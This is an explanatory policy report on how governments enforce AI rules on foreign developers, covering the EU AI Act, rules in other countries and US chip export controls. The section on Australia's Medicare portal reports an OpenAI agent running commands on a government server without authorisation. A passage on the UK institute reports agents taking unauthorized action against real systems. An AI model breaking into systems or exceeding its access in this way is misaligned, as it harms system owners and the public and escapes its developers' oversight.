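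The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Outside experts make up some of the difference. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, as its lead scientific adviser. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents and related research. But most members work in academia and serve part-time, so they can't read thousands of pages of test logs every week.

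Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, because seventy people might supervise five companies reasonably well but would struggle to check whether thirty had told the truth. But this focus could leave a smaller foreign developer largely unsupervised, and such a company may have less to lose in Europe.

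The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on large online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it might act. The law's main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months. Christoph writes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission has since opened more than a dozen investigations and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but has fined only three companies.

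| Company | Home state | DSA fine |
|---|---|---|
| X | United States | €120m |
| Temu | China | €200m |
| AliExpress | China | €550m |

These fines show that the Commission is willing to punish foreign companies, but it acts slowly. It did not fine Temu until May 2026, according to Eunews (2026). A frontier developer may replace its leading model several times during a case that lasts two or three years, so a ruling could concern a model that hardly anyone still uses.

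Counting fines understates the law's effect. For example, the Commission closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content. The Commission says that it aims to improve services, not to impose fines on principle, and that its decisions must be able to withstand a court challenge. The AI Act allows cases to be settled in the same way, through binding commitments. This may suit safety testing better than a fine would, because a developer could promise to repair its sandbox now instead of paying for the flaw in 2029.

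Two of the three companies fined under the DSA are Chinese, and the American one received the smallest fine. This may not be a coincidence, but the fines are too few to establish a pattern, and the Commission has been tougher on American companies under other laws. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

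Threats like this could make the Commission hesitate even when its legal case is strong. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, far less than a broad American tariff could cost European exporters. The commissioners who approve a fine also have to consider the car industry and the alliance with Washington. Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI politics whose work Schwab and colleagues review, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such companies should focus on how people use AI. The Google fine suggests that he may be too pessimistic about the Commission's willingness to act, but the Commission hasn't yet acted against a developer whose models European businesses rely on.

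That reliance also makes the threat to restrict a model less credible. If the Commission asked a developer to withdraw its leading model, European banks and hospitals would lose it while their competitors abroad kept it. French politicians objected when Washington cut off access to Fable 5 in June, and they would probably object if Brussels did the same. Withdrawal is therefore a plausible response to an obvious danger, such as a model that helps novices make pathogens, but a much less plausible one to a late incident report.

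### One model, or two sets of paperwork?

Even if the Commission enforces the Act well, people in Brazil or Kenya would benefit only if developers changed what they do everywhere. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, often led companies to change their practices worldwide, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to satisfy European regulators, then used the same systems elsewhere because running a separate, weaker version made no economic sense.

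In a 2026 work summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that the AI Act may not have the same effect, because companies can limit their compliance to the European market. A developer can sell an identical model in Lisbon and São Paulo but supply full risk assessments and disclosures only to its European customers. The extra documents add little cost because the developer has already paid to train the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a danger may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even then, he thinks the EU could influence developers only if it specified its requirements early enough.

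In a 2025 work that Schwab and colleagues also review, Iradukunda reaches the opposite conclusion about the Code of Practice. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to each product built on it. Making a different model for every market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the minimum standard worldwide for companies that have signed it.

The two arguments partly concern different duties. Developers can easily limit paperwork to Europe. OpenAI can report an incident to the AI Office without telling Brazil, and it can give a European customer documentation that a Brazilian one doesn't receive. A dangerous-capability test is much harder to confine to Europe, because the result applies to every copy of the model. If an evaluation finds that Heron can help a novice make a pathogen, its developer knows that the same model can do so in São Paulo. Security for the model's weights is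 similarly hard to confine, since a thief who steals them from an American data centre has the model that Europeans use.

Developers can train some safeguards into a model's weights, so that every customer gets them. They can also put filters around a finished model and vary them by customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could therefore give Europeans a stricter filter than Brazilians without training a second model, so Iradukunda's argument about cost doesn't hold for every safety measure.

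A developer might still use one filter everywhere for convenience, or because a disaster in Brazil would damage its reputation in Europe. But a stricter filter can annoy customers by refusing harmless requests, as Anthropic's did after the June order. If this reduces sales, the company has a reason to use the stricter filter only in Europe.

Iradukunda is probably right about evaluations and the security of weights, and Christoph about documents and incident reports. Neither argument shows how much of developers' testing is due to the EU. For example, outsiders tested Fable 5 before its release, when the Act's duties already applied but the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone. Anthropic had also signed the Code, was required by Californian law to follow its own safety framework, and wanted to avoid releasing a dangerous product, so the same tests might well have taken place without the Act.

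## What can other countries enforce against a foreign developer?

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market the size of the EU's. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues examined the rules that twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, had adopted or proposed by 30 July. The twenty also include the EU itself, France and Germany, so the totals probably make the other seventeen look better than they are.

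### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules on general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They usually recorded each relevant section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill as one provision, and noted whether it was binding and on whom. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. AI tools helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

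Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions nominally cover all four areas, but only five have more than one provision in each. The eleven seem to include France and Germany, where EU law fills gaps in national rules. They also include Japan and Kenya, although neither has a binding rule in any of the areas. South Africa has no relevant provisions.

Rules on evaluation, which a country would need in order to make a developer test its model, are the weakest. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow for an independent evaluator. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but the main text counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one. Under that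 article, companies are to endeavour to have high-impact systems verified before release. This is much weaker than a duty to run a test, so the abstract seems more accurate.

The paper is a draft, and its framework draws heavily on the EU AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. Counting provisions measures how much a government has written, not how strict it is. More importantly, Schwab and colleagues coded what the rules require and didn't observe whether companies obey them. A company might follow official guidance as if it were law, or ignore a statute that nobody enforces.

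### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea has the strongest rules outside the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, and to send the results to the science ministry. A foreign company without an address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes one of several size thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The representative submits the company's safety results and serves as the officials' contact in Seoul.

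The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would fine anyone. A frontier developer could easily afford that fine, but it has more reason to comply if it wants to stay on good terms with a country where it has millions of users. The Act is also less specific than the EU's about the worst dangers. Schwab and colleagues found that it covers risks such as those to public health and critical infrastructure, but doesn't name loss of control or help with making biological weapons.

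Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harms and give guidance. That guidance may still carry weight. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of telecoms suppliers that the government screened out on security grounds without naming them. But a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo and little business with the ministries may treat guidance as optional.

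The Japanese government can be firmer as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline, companies that sell it generative AI must meet testing requirements before release and again after a major update to the model. A developer that refuses can lose the contract, and Japan can buy from another supplier without a foreign court's help.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests whether models have dangerous capabilities and whether their safeguards work. It can download open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without asking the developer, but it can test other models only if companies choose to submit them. A company could stop submitting models without breaking the law. If the institute found that a new version of Heron could help a novice make a pathogen, it couldn't order the developer to delay the release.

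| | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on developers to manage frontier risks | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No | No |
| Who tests the models | Mainly the developers | Mainly the developers, with checks on government purchases | UK AISI, by agreement |
| What a developer risks by refusing | A small fine | Official displeasure and lost government contracts | No legal penalty |

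The institute's tests still give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. In July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. Such findings are useful to a British bank deciding how much to trust an agent, even if the government can't compel the agent's developer to act on them.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Canada also has a voluntary code for developers, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that it has little effect because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make evaluations mandatory, but none had passed by the end of July. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and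 two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance in its present form.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia learned that it could demand little from a developer whose agent had broken into a government website. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of some internal files and created a small test file.

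OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay caused more anger in Canberra than the damage did. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

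OpenAI sent the notice by email on 10 September, to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach.

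No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to give notice sooner. The Cyber Security Act 2024 has a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it applies to companies that make a ransomware or extortion payment, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), and OpenAI had paid no ransom. The Act also set up a Cyber Incident Review Board that can require information (Australian Government, 2024), but the board reviews incidents after the event, so it can't ask about one that nobody has reported. Australia's data-breach rules put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information, not on the intruder, and the agent apparently took no personal information.

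HeadTopics may overstate the case when it also reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is different from finding that no crime occurred. A prosecution would still be difficult, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI says it didn't intend its models to act as they did.

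According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said at parliamentary hearings in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report data breaches by their agents. They also acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report one. In effect, they admitted that a government depends on their goodwill.

On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, but it didn't publish the review's findings. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory, but the recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on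 Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document creates no new duty and sets no start date.

The government wants a more ambitious bill in 2027 to create a dedicated regulator that can evaluate models itself and impose large penalties. Developers might also have to publish safety frameworks and admit independent assessors, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian report. Officials are considering a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, only that the company had been careless.

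If Australia had had New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from the day OpenAI documented the breach, the company would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the deadline wouldn't have shortened the earlier 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. An Australian regulator would also have to rely on OpenAI's account of when it found out, unless it could get the company's internal records from the United States.

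### Closing the market or sending a bill

A government that can't collect a fine may still be able to remove a product from sale. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Within days, its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the regulator had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The same regulator has had much less success collecting its fine from Clearview AI.

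Italy can collect from Clearview only if the company pays voluntarily or an American court forces it to, whereas a regulator that wants an app removed from Italian stores can ask Apple and Google, which have plenty of business in Italy to protect. Even a victory in court doesn't solve the collection problem. In October 2025, a British tribunal ruled that UK data protection law did apply to Clearview, reviving a dispute over a £7.5 million fine that a lower tribunal had cancelled, but the ruling didn't give the British regulator any assets to seize.

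Restricting a service can also change how a company behaves. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in April once it had revised its privacy policy. It wanted Korean users, and a privacy policy is easy to change. We can't assume that it would have delayed a new model or let Korean inspectors into its laboratory to get downloads restored.

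Blocks also fail to stop all use. People who had already installed DeepSeek's app could keep it on their phones, and anyone could download its open-weight models and run them elsewhere. A ban is easier to enforce on banks and hospitals, because regulators already inspect them and can punish them directly. But it also takes away a tool they may need, as Washington's order on Fable 5 did.

How much a country can demand depends partly on how much profit a developer makes there. Suppose the developer of Heron earns a profit of $20 million a year in Kenya. If Kenya required special tests that cost $25 million a year, the developer would do better to leave. If Kenya asked only for copies of the incident reports the developer already sends to California, at a cost of $100,000 a year, complying would be worthwhile even if refusing carried only a 1% risk of losing the market, because the expected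 loss would be $200,000. A small country may therefore get more by asking for what larger jurisdictions already require than by writing a demanding law of its own.

### Regulating the companies that use the models

Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI and largely give up trying to constrain frontier development through their own laws. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks such attempts were always marginal and have become counterproductive. Earlier technology laws could reach across borders partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them. AI is now a strategic priority for Washington, which treats control over its own developers as a matter of sovereignty and won't let an international agreement bind it. Leicht also thinks the position of countries without frontier developers is getting worse, because they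 suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains.

In the December 2024 blog post *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer are more optimistic about what these countries can achieve by regulating use. They call them "deployer states" because local companies adapt and use foreign models. A regulator can fine such a company without help from abroad. They expect many small and medium-sized firms to compete in this market, so no single firm should be powerful enough to resist the regulator, and firms that follow the rules will want rivals punished for breaking them. Deployers also have reasons of their own to want safer models and to share liability with the developers.

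The United Arab Emirates' central bank already uses this kind of power. In its 2026 guidance, it tells licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance places no obligation on an American developer, but a developer that refuses the review may lose every bank in the country as a customer. Brazil could similarly tell its hospitals to buy Heron only if the developer promised in the contract to report serious incidents within three days.

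Leicht and Hacker's group disagree more about what else these countries can do than about deployers. Hacker and colleagues admit that only a few governments can enforce their laws on developers abroad, but they think the others could form coalitions and influence developers through technical standards. Many standards bodies give each national member one vote, so Kenya's vote would count as much as America's. The AI Act gives standards more power because companies that follow the official European ones are presumed to comply with it. This approach is sensible but slow. Schwab and colleagues report that there is still no official European standard for general-purpose models, more than a year after the Act's duties began.

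A larger weakness in the case for regulating deployers is that a developer can often do without them. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so in many countries the foreign developer is also the deployer. In the Medicare case, no Australian company had deployed the agent. OpenAI was running it internally, and it reached the portal over the open internet, so stricter rules for Australian banks and hospitals wouldn't have stopped it or helped the government learn of it any sooner. A hospital also can't discover from ordinary use whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and it may not have the staff to find out.

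## Who enforces the rules on access to computing power?

A developer can copy a model to another country in minutes, but someone has to make, ship, install and power each advanced AI chip. Officials can count chips, and they have only a few companies to watch. Nvidia, the leading designer, and its rival AMD are American, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of their advanced chips.

Ownership is concentrated too. The 90% figure that Woodward and Rogoyski use for the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power comes from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. An American company may run its chips abroad, in Malaysia or Norway for example. The host state can then inspect the building, while the US government can pressure the company and stop its next delivery of chips.

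Rules on access to chips can slow a careless developer down, but they don't require anyone to test a model.

### Four years of changing rules

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, to hinder the country's military modernisation. It tightened the controls a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the new rules covered less powerful chips and extended licensing to 43 countries, because China was using intermediaries abroad to get around the original ones. They also covered chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, a phrase that BIS later interpreted very broadly.

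In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that 18 allies were exempt. The United States would usually have granted licences for many other countries, up to a national cap, and refused them for the most sensitive destinations. Small buyers could have imported up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of computing power, each year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

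Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The restrictions on China stayed in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when it issued a replacement.

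Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the restrictions on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

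### One shipment, from factory to data centre

American rules can cover chips that never pass through the United States, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology. For example, the rules can apply when a Malaysian company orders 1,000 servers for a data centre in Johor, even if the Nvidia chips inside them were made in Taiwan.

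The first check takes place at the factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies. Under the November 2026 rule, these companies need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland & Knight. The requirement makes it harder for a Chinese company to order its own design through a front company, but it also disrupts legitimate designers in countries such as Israel, who can't qualify as authorised and need BIS's approval.

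Nvidia should pass that check easily, but the supplier of the servers now needs an export licence. Since 19 November, BIS has required one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, countries where it thinks chips are likely to be diverted. A buyer with an American headquarters or parent is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The hospital in São Paulo that wants to run Kimi K3 on its own servers therefore depends on the US government, unless it rents computing power from an exempt American company.

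Before applying, the supplier must find out who owns the Malaysian company and who will use the data centre. BIS can then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions.

US export controls still apply after the servers reach Johor. If the Malaysian company resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, the sale is a re-export and needs another US licence, even though neither company is American. A sale to another buyer in Johor is an "in-country transfer" and may need one too. The controls also cover a foreign-made machine containing the chips if the seller has reason to know that the machine will be used for a prohibited purpose.

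BIS can also do an end-user check after delivery, sending agents to the data centre to see whether the servers are there and who is using them. American agents have no right to force their way into a data centre in Johor, so the visit depends on the consent of the company or the Malaysian authorities. But a company that refuses may find it hard to get another licence.

### Renting what a company may not buy

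Until November 2026, a company in Hangzhou that couldn't lawfully buy these servers could apparently rent them. It could send its data to Johor, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as the controls tightened. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud providers.

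The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover cloud computing. In May 2025 it warned suppliers to look for signs that a data centre was training models with possible military or intelligence uses for Chinese companies, but it didn't ban ordinary rentals of computing power.

The November rule requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies and customers from other countries that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until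 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to train a model that exceeds the European and Californian thresholds. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, and that all the chips can work together.

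| Chips | Where the number comes from | Days to reach 10^25 operations | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Rental limit in the November 2026 rule | 386 | 3,858 |
| 1,700 | Annual allowance for small buyers under the Diffusion Rule | 170 | 1,702 |
| 150,000 | Chips approved for Tencent | 2 | 19 |

At the rental limit, a Chinese developer can adapt an existing model or answer customers' questions, but it would need more than ten years to reach the Californian threshold. It could rent 700 chips from each of 20 data centres to serve more customers. Training one large model across them would be much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. BIS also adds up the capacity of data centres that pool their work.

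The table also shows that BIS restricts the rental of 750 chips in Malaysia, even though the owner can cut off the user. Oddly, Commerce approved the sale of 150,000 chips to a single company in China, where nobody in Washington could switch them off.

BIS relies on suppliers to enforce the rental limit. A supplier must get records of the data centre's "know your customer" checks, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of its customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide these records. A data centre in Johor may not take a letter from the US government very seriously, but it will probably answer Nvidia's questions if it wants more chips. A Chinese developer might still conceal its identity by using a shell company in Singapore,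 and a data centre that earns a lot from the contract has little reason to investigate.

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the legal authority for all of these rules on access to computing power, because the Remote Access Security Act hasn't become law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the bill, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy.

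BIS also argues that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. It says the phrase "for an entity" already covered chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. The National Law Review ridicules the idea that this ban existed all along without companies noticing it. A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice would have a reasonable defence, but it might prefer to disclose the rental quietly if it needs BIS to license its next shipment.

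### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November that prosecutors had charged 17 people under the Trump administration in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments also reported that Commerce's penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase. They didn't say how many inspectors BIS has or how many shipments it checks, so we can't tell what share of the smuggling they catch.

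The same statement described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed's assets grew from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to company records reported in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Commerce began investigating that year after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents and Singaporean officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

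Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the stated reason was a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that diversion had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. According to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, one of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which called Apex's inclusion a mistake.

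The New York Times reported that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Business Times' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, woman tied to affair with Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. Megaspeed denies accusations that it diverted restricted chips to Chinese customers. It has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its processors, which could settle much of the dispute if the firm publishes a credible result.

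Press reports also say American officials suspect Alice Huang of working with Chinese intelligence. Reuters couldn't verify this, and Beijing denies it, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

On 1 December, Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended the closed hearing. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. His concession supports the claim that chips leak into China, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed sent them.

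Critics accuse Commerce of acting too slowly. The New York Times reports that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the Justice Department took over. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, considers even the listing ineffective because BIS didn't apply its rule on foreign-made products to Megaspeed. He argues that the company could therefore keep buying chips made abroad (HeadTopics, *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand may stop many of those shipments anyway.

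### What host states enforce themselves

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs repeated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it does punish fraud. If a buyer tells a supplier that servers will stay in Malaysia and then sends them to China, Singapore can prosecute the buyer for lying without enforcing the American ban. In February 2025, police raided 22 locations and charged three men with fraud over Dell and Supermicro servers, in a case involving $390 million in transactions.

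Singapore began investigating Megaspeed the same month and says no foreign government had asked it to. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. In February 2026, police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

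Singapore says it repeatedly asked the United States to help it get information from Supermicro, which is based in California, and received little assistance. American agents need Singapore's cooperation to inspect servers there, and Singaporean police need American cooperation to see Supermicro's records, so smugglers benefit when either government is slow to help.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two figures could help show whether the imported chips are in use at the data centre. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full load need about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a data centre has imported that many but never draws more than 2 megawatts, most of its chips are idle or somewhere else.

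The US government does much of the vetting for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates before they leave. The November rule requires a licence for these chips unless the US government has already approved every company involved.

Host states have reasons to cooperate even if they dislike American controls. The US Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions or add to the Entity List if a country tolerates evasion. Malaysia's data centre industry also depends on a steady supply of American chips, so Malaysia could lose far more than one smuggled shipment is worth.

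### What a chip's location proves

Inspectors can visit only a limited number of data centres, so American lawmakers want chips to report their location. One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a server. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, and a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China.

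A slow reply proves much less, because a 20-millisecond exchange could come from a chip 3,000 kilometres away or from one in Johor on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, broken or unplugged. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could also answer from a cheap computer in Johor while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

Even an accurate location signal doesn't identify who is using a chip. A chip in Johor can report its location correctly while training a model for a company in Hangzhou, so officials still need customer records to enforce the rental limit.

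Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The timing suggests political pressure mattered at least as much as any technical progress.

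### The defence bill

Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
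- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would have the US government negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then extend its own controls to foreign suppliers. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act as permanent, but the final text may differ. As of 4 December, lawmakers expected to release the defence package within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip provisions are much more likely to become law than most AI bills.

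A statute would give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a president to trade chips for other concessions. Enforcement would still depend on the same bureau, which is run by the administration.

### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the controls constrain them. About two dozen received approval to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, although Nvidia was already selling a better generation elsewhere. Others rented chips abroad. They would have had much less reason to do either if they could have bought enough equally good chips at home.

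It is harder to show that the chip shortage has made Chinese developers' models worse. It could explain part of the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests, but so could differences in training data, methods or money. K3 was clearly better at exploiting software flaws than the previous best open-weight model, so the controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from improving.

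Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad may have weakened US export controls more than smuggling has. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Chips rented abroad are still easier to police than chips smuggled into China, because their owner can cut off the customer and officials can at least ask to see the records.

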